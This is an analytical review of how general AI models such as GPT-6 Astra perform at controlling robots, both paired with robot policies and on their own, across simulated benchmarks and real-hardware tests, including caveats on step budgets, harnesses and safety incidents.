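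Astra did better when it could choose a walking speed, a turning rate or a position for the hands and leave the rest to pretrained body controllers. On HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks, it scored higher than the best of three published reinforcement-learning methods on 13 of 30 tasks. The scores are total rewards collected during a task, not success rates. Astra met the benchmark's threshold for success on six tasks. Galbot didn't test direct control on these tasks, and Astra had exact information about the scene and controllers that could already walk. The comparison therefore shows how useful the whole system is, not how much Astra contributed.

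The Joint Research Team tried a similar division of labor on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1. Astra sent speed commands to the manufacturer's fast walking controller, and the robot turned, approached its target and stopped in all three attempts. In a separate test, Astra set the arm's joint angles and opened and closed the hand, and the robot picked up and dropped an object in two of three attempts. Astra's reasoning took up about 90% of each run, and a single attempt with the arm took more than an hour. The walking controller kept the robot stable during these delays, which made them tolerable.

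### Training a policy to be directed

In most of these systems, the policy had learned to do whole tasks from the beginning, and the general model then interrupted it or called it halfway through. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation*, think many failures come from this mismatch. They define a policy's handoff boundary as the set of situations from which it can reliably finish a command:

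B = {o : P(o, u) ≥ 1 − ε}

Here, o is what the robot observes at the handoff, u is the command, P is the policy's chance of completing it, and ε is the failure rate the designer will accept. If ε is 0.2, the boundary contains every starting situation from which the policy succeeds at least 80% of the time. An earlier system, Harness VLA, often retried a failed grasp from outside this region. On those retries, the gripper was on average 8 centimetres from the nearest path in the policy's training data, and only 37% of the attempts with such a retry succeeded.

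Fang's team trained π0.5 on short recordings of contact, such as picking up a stapler, from many starting positions near the object. The general model then needed only a simple rule. The model moves the fingertips to a point 8 to 12 centimetres above the place to grasp, gives π0.5 a short command, lets it run for up to eight seconds and checks the result. If the grasp fails, the model moves the gripper back to a suitable starting point and tries again.

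With Claude Opus 5.5 in charge, the system succeeded in 98.4% of attempts in randomised scenes on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark. Harness VLA reached 72%, and π0.5 alone reached 40%. On 26 RoboDojo tasks, the new system scored 69.2% and Harness VLA 40.8%. Adding only the new policy to Harness VLA raised its RoboTwin score from 72% to 93%, and adding only the handoff rule raised it to 86%. So part of the problem was how the models worked together, and better instructions could fix some of it without new robot data.

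The choice of general model still mattered, since with the same policy Opus 5.5 reached 98.7% on 30 of the RoboTwin tasks and Astra reached 83.3%. This differs from Google's finding that a larger planner hardly helps, perhaps because the general model here has to position the gripper as well as choose the next step.

Fang and colleagues then used the system's successes to train the policy further. They removed failed grasps and needless adjustments, had the general model repeat the cleaned-up tasks, and added the new recordings to the training data. Afterwards the policy could take over earlier, and the system needed about 40% fewer calls to the general model with no drop in its success rate. In one example, the policy put a cup on a coaster in a single call. If this works more widely, the general model would be needed mostly while a task is new, and the policy would gradually take over routine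 jobs.

### A lasting division or a temporary one

The best argument that the pairing will last is that most moments in a movement don't need much thought. When Astra could change anything π0.5 proposed on RoboDojo, it mostly let the movement continue. A large model that chose every small movement would spend nearly all its computation on decisions a small model can make. Faster chips will speed up small models too, so a small controller should keep its advantage in reaction time.

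Astra is also much slower than dedicated robot models. In real-robot tests by the AI company Luma, it took about 19 seconds per turn. Astra would have to be about 40 times faster to look at the scene every half second, as the robot model π0 does, and almost 1,000 times faster to choose 50 separate commands per second. *VICTR* (2026), a study of in-context learning for VLAs, included a trial in which Astra controlled a robot directly. The study concluded that Astra was already a capable planner but that robot-specific policies still had the advantage in physical execution.

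The best argument against pairing is that a general model could learn the controller's skills itself. Fang's team expects this in the long run, even though it built a paired system. General models learned to use computers through large-scale practice, and the team believes they can learn to control robots the same way. When the team tested Opus 5.5 with direct control, the model passed five of eight RoboDojo set-ups with open-ended instructions on its first attempt and none of the eight that required precision. In one failure, it let go of a charger plug before the plug was fully in the socket. This lack of precision is a serious weakness, but practice could perhaps correct it.

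Luma's own system provides some evidence for this. *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (Pikus, Saunders et al., 2026) starts with Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open model that can read images. The model's plans had the right objects, destination and order in 95% of simulated scenes, but only 36% of its movement commands were correct. After it practised 40 simple tasks in simulation, learning from its own successes, 85% of its commands were correct. On real tasks, the resulting model, ZAP, and Astra each succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts, but ZAP took about a third of the time. ZAP had used no recordings from real robots and had no separate policy to direct.

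ZAP weakens the case for permanently pairing a huge general model with a robot policy, because one fairly small model did both jobs. But that model was poor at moving the arm until it had practised with simulated robots, so ZAP doesn't show that general training is enough. It also took about six seconds per turn and relied on conventional software to carry out its movements, so a fast controller is still needed.

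General models may be able to supply some of the fast software themselves. In the *VICTR* trial, Astra wrote a program that sent the robot 30 targets per second. Astra planned one to three seconds of movement, waited while the program carried it out, then looked at the scene again before planning more. Such a program keeps the arm moving smoothly during each stretch, but it can respond to a slipping cup only if Astra has written that response into it.

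The pairing therefore looks most likely to be temporary for picking things up and putting them down, where Astra alone already beat the pair on RoboLab and ZAP worked without being paired. The case for a trained controller is much stronger for moving objects within the hand. Galbot's trained policies were furthest ahead of Astra on tasks like turning an object with the fingers, which ZAP's robot never had to do because it had two-fingered grippers.

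## Whether general models beat robot models in simulation

In most simulated tests researchers have published since September, GPT-6 Astra succeeded more often than the robot models it was compared with. Its lead ranges from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points. On the RoboDojo benchmark, a robot model overtook it within about a month.

Zhang and colleagues used simulation for their main comparison partly because running dozens of robot models on the same hardware would be impractical. But most simulators pause while a model computes its next action, so the model can take a minute to decide without penalty.

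### RoboDojo: good at instructions, poor at precise work

RoboDojo sorts its 42 tabletop tasks into five groups. In the Precision tasks, such as inserting a key, a small error in the arm's path can ruin the attempt. The Long-Horizon tasks have many stages, and the Memory tasks depend on something the robot saw earlier. The Generalization tasks run in both standard and randomised scenes. The eight Open tasks call for skills that appear in the training data but use kinds of instruction that don't, according to *RoboDojo* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark.

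Zhang's team gave Astra 50 attempts at each task, 2,100 in all, and it succeeded in 472 (22.48%). The team compared this with the 40 robot models on RoboDojo's public leaderboard on 10 September. The best, DM0.5, had a success rate of 19.34%, and more than half were below 3%. The average gives the five groups equal weight.

| Task group | Astra | DM0.5 | Best robot model in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
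| Generalization | 30.50% | 10.95% | 17.00% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% | 20.42% |
| Long-Horizon | 8.25% | 19.50% | 32.25% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% | 47.44% |
| Open | 31.00% | 2.08% | 4.42% |
| Average | 22.48% | 19.34% | |

Astra leads only on the Generalization and Open tasks. Without the Open tasks, its average would be 20.4% and DM0.5's would be 23.7%, so the ranking depends on how much weight unfamiliar instructions get. Chance is a smaller concern, since over 2,100 attempts it would typically move Astra's score by no more than about two points either way.

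The results differ far more on individual tasks than on average. In push_T, where the robot has to push a T-shaped block into a set position, Astra succeeded in 60.0% of attempts and the best robot model in 0.7%. In build_tower, Astra succeeded in 2.0% and the best robot model in 78.7%.

One likely reason is that mistakes are harder to recover from when stacking than when pushing. After a poor push, the block is still on the table, and Astra can look again and push from another side. A stacking mistake can topple the tower, and in one recorded attempt Astra knocked down the blocks it had already stacked while reaching for the next one. This doesn't explain why the robot models did so badly at push_T, though, since RoboDojo supplies demonstrations of that task.

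The contrast is clearest in RoboDojo's games. Astra presumably knows how to play noughts and crosses, but it never completed the robot version, while the best robot model did so in 58.7% of attempts. In make_kong, a task with mahjong tiles, Astra could identify the tile that matched the opponent's but failed all 50 attempts, while the best robot model succeeded in 90%. Astra did better when the thinking was harder than the movement. In a task where the robot must solve an equation, Astra succeeded in 40% of attempts and the best robot model in none.

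### How quickly robot models caught up

The best score on RoboDojo was rising fast before Astra arrived. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, a paper on a VLA from the electronics company Xiaomi, reports that the model scored 20.07, against a previous best of 13.07. These are partial-credit scores out of 100, not success rates. By 10 September DM0.5 had reached 24.90. Astra scored 28.97 on the same scale, a smaller improvement on the record than Xiaomi's.

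The next record came from a robot model, the world action model Awomo-0.5. Its success rate of 29.6% was about seven percentage points above Astra's result in Zhang's test. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports it as the best published rate for a robot model as of 12 October.

Awomo-0.5 made its most notable gains on the Open tasks, where robot models had done very poorly. In September, the best of the 40 models succeeded in 4.4% of attempts at those tasks. Awomo-0.5 succeeded in 22.9%, still behind Astra's 31.0%, though it beat Astra by 50% to 40% on the equation task.

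Awomo-0.5's results are some evidence against OpenAI's prediction that separate robot models will fall behind. Within weeks, the robot model had closed much of the gap in the area where general models seemed to have the advantage. But general models have also improved, and Claude Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's success rate on the same benchmark. Some of Awomo-0.5's progress may also not carry over to other tests, because developers can see on a public leaderboard where their robot models are weak and train for those tasks.

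### RoboLab-120: no demonstrations for either side

RoboLab-120 has no training set, so neither Astra nor the robot models can learn from demonstrations of its tasks, which makes it a cleaner test than RoboDojo. Its 120 tasks involve selecting, rearranging, stacking and reorienting objects. The benchmark can test robot models in simulation even if they were trained only on real-world recordings.

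In its twelve-benchmark study, the Joint Research Team found that Astra succeeded in 57.1% of attempts on the normal step budget. The best robot model on Nvidia's leaderboard in mid-October was FLUX 3 Action, with 42.9%. By 5 December the leaderboard listed a better one, Lakeside, with 51.0%, which cut Astra's lead from 14 percentage points to six.

The leaderboard partly shows where the remaining lead comes from. On it, an agent called SenseNova-RoboRSI succeeded in 685 of 1,200 attempts, again 57.1%. This is almost certainly the same result, because the Joint Research Team's harness is based on one called SenseNova-RoboRSI. The agent was barely ahead of Lakeside on simple tasks, 59.4% to 57.6%, but led by 12 points on moderately difficult tasks and by eight on complex ones. Its largest lead, 54.1% to 30.7%, came on tasks that involve stacking or turning objects, or working out how to use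 them. On instructions that involve counting and spatial relations, however, a robot model called BiMind v0.5 beat the agent by three points.

Other researchers got better results from Astra on RoboLab. *Astranomy*, an Nvidia study, reports 66.3% when Astra controls the robot directly and 74.8% when it works through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The Joint Research Team also got a higher figure, 69.2%, when it allowed up to ten times as many steps. In Galbot's test of ten RoboLab tasks, Astra reached 98%.

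These scores differ for several reasons. More steps give Astra more chances to correct a failed grasp. A coding agent can write and run programs to calculate positions instead of estimating them, which probably accounts for some of the gain with Codex. The two direct-control results come from different harnesses, and their nine-point difference is well within the range that harness changes have produced elsewhere. Galbot's ten tasks may also have been easier than average, since the robot model π0.5 did better on them (36%) than on all 120 (28.0%).

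Results also depend on what the robot can sense. AMP1, the top agent on Nvidia's leaderboard, succeeds 86.0% of the time. The leaderboard doesn't list the general model inside AMP1, but its code for the agent's inputs includes a D, presumably for depth measurements, which most of the robot models on the list lack. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Astra did much better with depth data than without it.

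Astra's published scores across all 120 tasks range from 57.1% to 74.8%. That range is about three times as wide as the gap between Astra's lowest score and the best robot model's score, so a company choosing between the two kinds of model would learn little from a single figure.

Nvidia reports that robot models rank in much the same order on RoboLab as on RoboArena, a test that uses real robots. This is a good reason to trust RoboLab for comparing robot models. It's less clear that Astra's rank would also hold on real robots, because Astra benefits more than robot models do from a simulator that waits for it to respond.

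### RoboMME: remembering what happened earlier

Astra had one of its clearest wins on RoboMME, a benchmark of 16 tasks that a robot can't solve from the current image alone. In one task, the robot watches a video in which containers cover some coloured cubes and then swap places. It must lift the container hiding the cube it was told to find. In other tasks, it must count repetitions or copy a movement it has just seen.

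In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) ran Astra on all 800 test episodes. Astra received an image for every 0.15 seconds of simulated time. The whole history, including Astra's own descriptions of events, stayed in one conversation. Astra chose each gripper position, and the benchmark's path planner moved the arm there.

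Astra succeeded in 737 episodes (92.1%). The best leaderboard entry, PonderPounce-9B, reached 60.8% after training on 1,587 RoboMME demonstrations. Its developers reported 75.5% with about nine times as much training data.

In another system, Astra did the planning and a VLA trained on RoboMME moved the arm. This system succeeded 79.1% of the time, 13 percentage points less than Astra alone. The result is evidence against pairing the two models, at least for tasks like these, but the systems differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the VLA.

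Astra also scored slightly higher than human players, who averaged 90.5%. But the players only chose skills from a menu, and software with full knowledge of the scene carried out those skills. So the comparison is about memory and judgment, and doesn't show that Astra controls an arm better than a person.

The robot model was clearly better on two tasks. In StopCube, a cube slides back and forth across a target, and the robot has to press a button to stop it on the right pass. Astra succeeded in 54% of attempts and PonderPounce-9B in 82.7%. Of Astra's 23 failures, 12 happened because the robot's fingers touched the button while still getting into position, and the other 11 because it pressed too late.

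In MoveCube, Astra again succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the robot model. All 23 failures came when it had to push the cube, either with the closed gripper or with a stick. Astra correctly described how the demonstration had moved the cube, but it declared the task finished with the gripper still closed, and the benchmark counts a push as successful only if the gripper is open at the end. Astra may have failed more because it didn't know this rule than because it controlled the arm poorly.

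Jedlicki's team changed Astra's prompt after seeing results on the test episodes. In an earlier full run, Astra failed all 50 attempts at one task because the front camera faces the robot and Astra confused left and right. After the team added a note about this to the prompt, Astra succeeded in 49 of 50. This departs from good practice, but it had little effect on the total score. The differences the team reports imply that the earlier run scored roughly 85% to 87%, still far above the robot model.

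Astra's result here is much better than its 38.67% on RoboDojo's Memory tasks. The benchmarks differ, but part of the gap probably comes from Zhang's harness, which kept only the most recent images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their Memory score depends on this limit as well as on the model.

### Twelve benchmarks, with normal and extended step budgets

The Joint Research Team ran Astra on RoboDojo, RoboLab and ten other benchmarks. For all except RoboLab, Astra first studied training data or practised, and prepared notes, images and code to use in the test. The team measured success with the normal step limit and again with up to ten times as many steps. The extended runs continued with the scene as Astra had left it.

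The table shows Astra's results without a trained robot policy. The comparison column shows the best published result from October, excluding agents built around general models.

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Best published result | Astra, normal budget | Astra, up to ten times the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long++ | Sequences of tabletop tasks | 82.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO-PRO | Altered tabletop tasks | 50.0% | 98.3% | 99.3% |
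| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | Longer sequences | 44.0% | 82.2% | 98.9% |
| RoboDojo | Varied two-armed tasks | 29.6% | 27.6% | 81.9% |
| RoboLab | Varied tasks without training data | 42.9% | 57.1% | 69.2% |
| SIMPLE | Humanoid movement and handling | 92.5% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| BEHAVIOR | Household activities | 14.8% | 37.0% | not run |
| DexJoCo | Robot hands | 40.3% | 78.2% | 87.3% |
| Bench2Dex | Robot hands | 25.5% | 25.6% | 61.5% |
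| VLN-CE RxR | Following directions | 76.5% | 82.0% | 90.0% |
| VLN-CE R2R | Following directions | 77.4% | 80.0% | 88.0% |
| LHPR-VLN | Long journeys with several goals | 2.4% | 21.1% | 28.9% |

On the normal budget, Astra is ahead on ten benchmarks, level on Bench2Dex and two points behind on RoboDojo. The RoboDojo run had only five attempts per task, or 210 in total, so that gap could easily be chance. The study's summary gives a higher normal-budget figure for RoboDojo, 54.2%, but that is for Astra paired with π0.5.

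Some of the largest leads are on the LIBERO benchmarks. LIBERO-PRO changes familiar tasks to expose robot models that have memorised their training scenes. It does this very effectively, so it suits a model that can interpret a new scene. On LIBERO-Long++ and LIBERO-Ultra-Long, Astra also received the order of the skills and the positions of the objects from the simulator, which a robot in a real kitchen would have to work out for itself.

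The extended budget helped most on tasks where a failed movement can be repeated. On RoboDojo's Precision tasks, Astra's success rate rose from 15% to 87.5%. It eventually plugged in a charger in all five trials, but the same team's attempts to insert plugs with real robots all failed.

Extra steps don't help once the damage is permanent. When pouring liquid into a cup, Astra succeeded in 60% of attempts on both budgets, and in one failure the cup had tipped over and spilled its contents on the table. Sometimes Astra used the extra steps to undo its own work. After putting away a laptop and hanging up a pair of headphones, it went back to adjust an earcup and pulled the headphones off their stand.

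Astra also had trouble detecting whether it had finished, and more steps help only if the model can detect what is still wrong. In one attempt to hang mugs on pegs, it treated a mug as hanging because the handle overlapped a peg in the camera image, but the mug ended up on the table.

### A humanoid that plays the piano but can't load the washing

The Joint Research Team took its humanoid tests from an existing benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), published on 25 November, introduces a new benchmark in which general models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

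The ten tasks are modelled on household and light industrial work. For each task, a model gets five practice episodes in different scenes and can keep only the files it writes, such as notes and code. It then makes ten scored attempts in new rooms, with different lighting, layouts and task details, such as a toy piano task that may use a different melody.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 71.0 out of 100, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. These scores include partial credit. GPT-6.2 Astra fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts, while Fable 5.2 fully completed 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol 41.

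GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing the piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor. Every model also walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. If those attempts count as complete successes, these four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks.

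The models did worst at ordinary housework. In a task that required putting a dish into a dishwasher rack, the dish ended up there in only five of 90 episodes across all the models. In another, the robot had to move laundry from a chair into a washing machine, and no model finished with any items in the drum.

The original Astra folded clothes in 72% of attempts on RoboDojo, so the softness of cloth can't be the whole explanation. But those clothes lay on a table in front of two fixed arms. A humanoid has to gather loose laundry with its fingers, carry it and reach through a small opening, and Artificial Analysis allowed only five practice episodes.

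It reports scores only for language models, so the test ranks general models against one another and can't show whether a robot model trained on laundry would have done better. It does show that a model can be very good at planning and still fail at a chore whose plan is obvious.

### What each side had to work with

Direct comparisons between the two kinds of model are never quite equal. On RoboDojo, Zhang's team gave Astra a description of each task and of the stages that earn points, which the robot models on the leaderboard did not have. This text added little to the task of lifting a named object beyond the rule that the object must rise at least 10 centimetres, but for a task with many stages, a list of the stages is close to a plan.

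But developers of robot models could train them on demonstrations of 34 of the 42 tasks, which are probably more useful than a paragraph of text. The Joint Research Team made the information more equal by letting Astra study the demonstrations too. This means most of the twelve results aren't zero-shot, and they are weak evidence about performance on a new task for which nobody has recorded an example.

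The comparison is harder to defend when Astra has an extended budget. The published results for robot models all come from normal budgets, and the Joint Research Team didn't rerun those models with ten times as many steps. Some robot models can try again after a failed grasp, so they might benefit from extra steps too, though perhaps less than Astra because they're worse at changing strategy. Astra's 81.9% on RoboDojo is best read as a measure of what it can do with extra steps, and shouldn't be compared directly with Awomo-0.5's 29.6%, which came from a normal budget.

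The two models also controlled the robot through different interfaces. On RoboMME, Astra specified gripper positions and a path planner worked out how to reach them, while PonderPounce-9B output joint angles. The leaderboard accepts both. The planner handles much of the geometry for Astra, but specifying one position at a time makes it harder to handle moving objects or maintain steady pressure. Zhang and colleagues note that some failures may come from this limitation rather than from the model.

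Pausing the simulation clock while Astra computes favours it more consistently. RoboDojo's normal budgets correspond to between 8 and 76 seconds of robot movement, but in the Joint Research Team's runs, Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing for each attempt. A real conveyor belt would carry the object out of reach in that time.

To see what happens without the pause, the team built a simulated apartment where time continues while the model thinks. They asked Astra to do tasks such as making breakfast, without giving it demonstrations. Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but the burner stayed on for about another 90 seconds and the egg charred.

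Some of its other mistakes had nothing to do with speed. It left a refrigerator open for almost eight minutes while it carried fruit to a table. It also kept pushing the handle of an unfamiliar tap instead of turning it, until the sink overflowed. The team selected these examples and didn't report a success rate or any trial of a robot model in the apartment. The examples are still useful because most benchmarks check only the final state and would have missed the open refrigerator.

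OpenAI hasn't released Astra's weights, and Zhang's team could not measure how much material about the benchmarks was in the model's training data. Prior exposure is a bigger concern for LIBERO, which has been public since 2023, than for RoboDojo, whose paper appeared two months before Astra's release.

### Which comparisons hold up

Most of these objections don't apply to Astra's lead on RoboLab. Neither side had demonstrations, the step budget was normal, and the result comes from 1,200 attempts. But Astra beat Lakeside by only six points, and another robot model could close that gap. The RoboMME result is also solid as a comparison of complete systems. A 31-point lead is too large for the prompt change to explain, and the robot model had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own demonstrations.

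The robot model Awomo-0.5 has passed Astra, which had been first on RoboDojo, but the difference between kinds of task remains. Astra did much worse than Awomo-0.5 at precise work with two different harnesses, at least when it had to finish in the usual number of steps. Under that limit, it succeeded in 4% of attempts at the Precision tasks in Zhang's test and 15% in the Joint Research Team's, where it had studied demonstrations. Awomo-0.5 succeeded in 33.5%.

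These results cover only robot models that their developers chose to enter. Google's Gemini Robotics 2.5, Generalist's GEN-1.5 and Figure's Helix aren't on the RoboDojo list of 10 September or the RoboLab list of 5 December. Physical Intelligence's newest entry on either list is π0.5, although the company has since published π0.7. Even Nvidia's own leaderboard has an older GR00T model instead of GR00T 2, and Nvidia has paused submissions while it revises the process.

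The missing models might do much better than the listed ones. They might also do worse than their makers' demonstrations suggest, since a model trained on real camera images can struggle with simulated ones. Until someone tests them on the same tasks, the evidence supports saying that Astra beats many published robot models in simulation, but not that it beats the best robot models.

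## How general models perform on real robots

On real robots, as in simulation, GPT-6 Astra is good at moving solid objects but poor at fitting one thing precisely into another. Its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, does better at some harder tasks, including two that no earlier model had completed in the same test. But the physical tests are much smaller than the simulated ones, and few of them compare a general model with a dedicated robot model on the same hardware.

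### A block, a bowl and a puzzle piece

In the weeks after Astra's release, people posted videos of it doing tasks such as slicing cucumbers and moving blocks. Wenli Xiao, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, recorded a person doing a new task, gave the video to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and had Astra copy the task with a robot arm. Astra succeeded on the first try, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

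A video like this shows that Astra can do a task once, but not how often it fails. When Zhang and colleagues gave Astra a single demonstration for each of 340 simulated set-ups, it succeeded less often overall than it had without one. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that Astra's abilities had "kind of shocked people" but that "currently it's not very useful".

In September, Robocurve, a start-up that tests AI models on physical robots, connected Astra to a robot arm and asked it to put a red block in a bowl. Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 tries. It was then asked to fit a round puzzle piece into its recess, and succeeded in two of 20.

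The gap is too wide to be chance, even with only twenty tries. By the same standard calculation as before, the block result is compatible with a true success rate of about 76% to 99%, and the puzzle result with one of about 3% to 30%.

Both jobs begin with finding an object, gripping it and carrying it somewhere, but the final placement needs much more precision for a puzzle piece than for a bowl. The piece has to line up almost exactly with its recess, while a bowl is wide enough to allow an error of a few centimetres. In Zhou and colleagues' simulated tests, Astra's depth estimates were off by 2 to 4 centimetres on average, which would nearly always matter for the puzzle piece but rarely for the bowl.

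Robocurve may have worked with OpenAI on this test. Its Astra report is in a section of its website that is named after OpenAI and that Williams links to, and Zhang and colleagues list the report among those released with Astra. Neither fact shows that OpenAI paid for the test or chose the tasks, and a purely promotional test would probably have left out the puzzle. Robocurve is a public benefit corporation (a business with a stated social purpose) and publishes its work as open source, according to *Robocurve*, a profile by Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backs it. Zhang's team raises a different concern, that these early reports used small sets of tasks the testers had designed themselves.

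### Eight robots in October

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports the widest physical test of the original Astra. The Joint Research Team, which also ran the twelve simulated benchmarks, connected Astra to eight robots: three single arms, a pair of arms with grippers, a pair with jointed hands, two wheeled robots and a humanoid.

This time, a person wrote Astra a description of each robot instead of providing demonstrations. The description could include the robot's joint limits, camera positions, safety rules and, on some robots, advice such as where to grip an object. A trial could normally last up to an hour. An operator held an emergency stop throughout, and a person judged success from the physical result, not from what Astra reported.

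| Task | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth with a single arm | 2 of 4 |
| Inserting a plug, on three different robots | 0 of 11 |
| Navigating and searching with a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Grasping with jointed hands, without prepared grasps | 0 of 3 |
| Grasping with jointed hands, with grasps a person had written | 3 of 3 |

The results for rigid objects agree well with those of Robocurve's block test, which used different hardware and testers. Astra also adjusted to some unexpected changes. For example, when the arm bumped the bowl it was supposed to fill, Astra planned a new movement to the bowl's new position.

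Astra failed just as consistently at inserting a plug, on three different robots. After eleven failures, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, so it might occasionally succeed. The cloth result is much less reliable, because it comes from four trials and the team had no common standard for how neat a fold had to be.

The results with jointed hands cast doubt on the claim that Astra can run any robot from a written description. Astra couldn't complete a single grasp until a person worked out how the fingers should close and wrote ready-made movements for it. That skill came from a human expert, not from robot data or Astra's general training. The team calls this kind of preparation expert prompt engineering and found that its quality directly affected the outcome.

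Astra could write some of the preparation itself. Before working with the wheeled Galaxea R1 Pro, it read the manufacturer's documents, queried the robot's sensors and controllers without moving anything, and wrote a profile of the robot, which it used at the start of every task. This could save an engineer a good deal of time with a new robot. But a profile records facts about the robot, not the kind of skill that the jointed hands needed.

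A smaller experiment the same month suggests that Astra controls robots better when it chooses movements from what it sees. Toloka, which supplies data for training and testing AI models, tried several ways of controlling a two-armed Trossen robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that when Astra worked from camera images, it picked out and handled the right object 90% of the time on the harder of two tests, compared with 30% for conventional control software. On the easier test, Astra succeeded only 25% of the time when it had to pick from a list of ready-made motions described in words.

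The opposite happened with the jointed hands, where Astra did poorly until it was given ready-made movements. Such movements seem to help when they supply a skill the model lacks and hurt when they keep it from adjusting. However, Toropov compared Astra with hand-written software, so the results can't show whether it would have beaten a robot model on the same arms.

Artificial Analysis also began testing general models on physical robot arms in its own laboratory, and published a preview, AA-Robotics v0.1, in October. It calls the arm tests a first step, and the next was the simulated humanoid that can't load the washing.

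### What changed with GPT-6.2 Astra

The best evidence of progress on real hardware comes from XDOF, a company that builds infrastructure for robotics. Its Ember-0 test has 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, with 30 trials of each. XDOF runs the trials on six robot stations at once and can finish all 480 in a day, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). People then label the completed steps, fumbled grasps and collisions in each trial.

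The tasks test many different abilities. In one, the robot has to pull a towel to bring the soft toy lying on it within reach. In another, it tilts a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl. The robot must also find a hidden marker pen, follow an instruction written on a red sticky note and move a crisp without breaking it.

The original Astra averaged a 19.6% success rate on these tasks. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%. If every task had its full 30 trials, successes rose from about 94 to about 198, an increase far too large to be chance.

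The biggest improvement was in picking up bread with tongs, where the success rate rose from 10% to 90%. All 16 tasks count equally, so that one accounts for 5 of the 21.6 percentage points gained. The other 15 improved by nearly 18 points on average, so the progress was fairly broad. Using tongs is demanding because the robot has to control the tip of a tool it is holding as well as its own gripper.

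GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope and to unfold a T-shirt in this test. Both tasks are difficult because the object changes shape every time the robot touches it. The robots have no sense of touch, so the model has to track corners and creases from camera images alone, and it can't adjust a movement while working out the next one. Before November, XDOF had run 143 valid trials of the T-shirt task with various models, and all had failed. If those models had any chance of success, it was probably below about 2%, so GPT-6.2 Astra's success is unlikely to be luck alone. 量子位 gives no success rate for either task, so these first successes don't show that the model can do them reliably.

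OpenAI's developer account reposted the results, and Greg Brockman praised them. This publicity came after the test and is not evidence that OpenAI was involved in it. XDOF expects models to master Ember-0 soon, but the best general model still fails more than half of the trials.

Researchers may soon find it easier to directly compare general models with robot models on real hardware. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) describes RoboColosseum, a project with the AI platform Hugging Face that gives researchers access to more than 100 physical robots in 140 environments. Its organisers plan to offer 10,000 hours of testing and publish a record of every attempt, including failures.

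GPT-6.2 Astra reached the top of RoboColosseum's ranking for the SO-101, a cheap robot arm, within a day, according to an announcement by Jiafei Duan of the National University of Singapore reported by 量子位. The ranking uses Elo ratings, a system also used in chess, in which a competitor's rating rises when it beats a highly rated opponent. The ratings show which model does better but not how often it succeeds, so a model could lead the ranking while failing most of its attempts. The order might also differ on a machine built for precise work.

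### Why retrying is riskier on hardware

In simulation, Astra's success rate on the RoboDojo benchmark roughly tripled when it had more steps for retries. A real robot can retry too, but a failed attempt may break something or shut the robot down.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that a single try succeeds, and d the chance that a failed try ends the whole trial. The robot gets another try only if it fails without ending the trial, which has probability r = (1 − p)(1 − d). The chance of succeeding within n tries is then

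S = p(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

A model that depends on retrying can look much better in simulation than on a workbench, where a failure can end the trial. Suppose a model gets a plug into a socket on 20% of its tries. In a simulator where failures do no lasting harm, d is zero, and the model has an 89% chance of succeeding within ten tries. If one failure in four ends the trial, that chance falls to about 50%, and allowing another 90 tries would add almost nothing. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the model doesn't improve between tries, though Astra sometimes does.

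Many of the Joint Research Team's trials ended because a robot arm stopped and Astra couldn't restart it. An arm's controller usually stops the machine when it meets more force than it should. One arm stopped when its gripper touched the table while folding thin cloth, and another had a collision fault in two of its three attempts to insert a plug. These faults make tight fits especially hard, because such tasks take more tries than others and each try pushes one hard object against another.

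Overheating also ended some attempts. During repeated grasps with the jointed hands, some finger joints stalled under load. Astra received no direct measurement of the strain it was causing, and the only protection was a temperature limit it had set itself. The attempt stopped when the hand reached that limit, 62°C. On the Galaxea R1 Pro, an overheated torso ended both attempts to collect flowers.

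A robot model would have the same motors and safety stops, but a fast one can ease off within a fraction of a second of meeting resistance, provided it can sense the resistance and has learned to do so. Astra usually detects resistance only after the movement has finished. Softer grippers would make contact gentler with either kind of model, and force readings, which helped Astra in Zhou and colleagues' simulated contact tasks, might let a general model stop pushing sooner.

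### Accidents and dangerous instructions

Zhang and colleagues made simulation their main test partly for safety. An unsafe movement can halt data collection on a real robot, and such movements damaged equipment in their own hardware tests. The team also warns that the software that checks Astra's targets doesn't guarantee a collision-free path. For example, a glass jar can stand between the robot and a target within its reach.

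The Joint Research Team's operators could use the emergency stop at any moment, so the team's success rates are for a robot under constant supervision. In a home, the person nearest the robot might be a child rather than a trained operator. The team's simulated apartment showed some of what could go wrong. While tidying a desk, Astra focused on the book in its gripper, knocked other things to the floor and pushed a monitor out of place with the robot's elbow. A test that checked only the book's position would have missed these errors.

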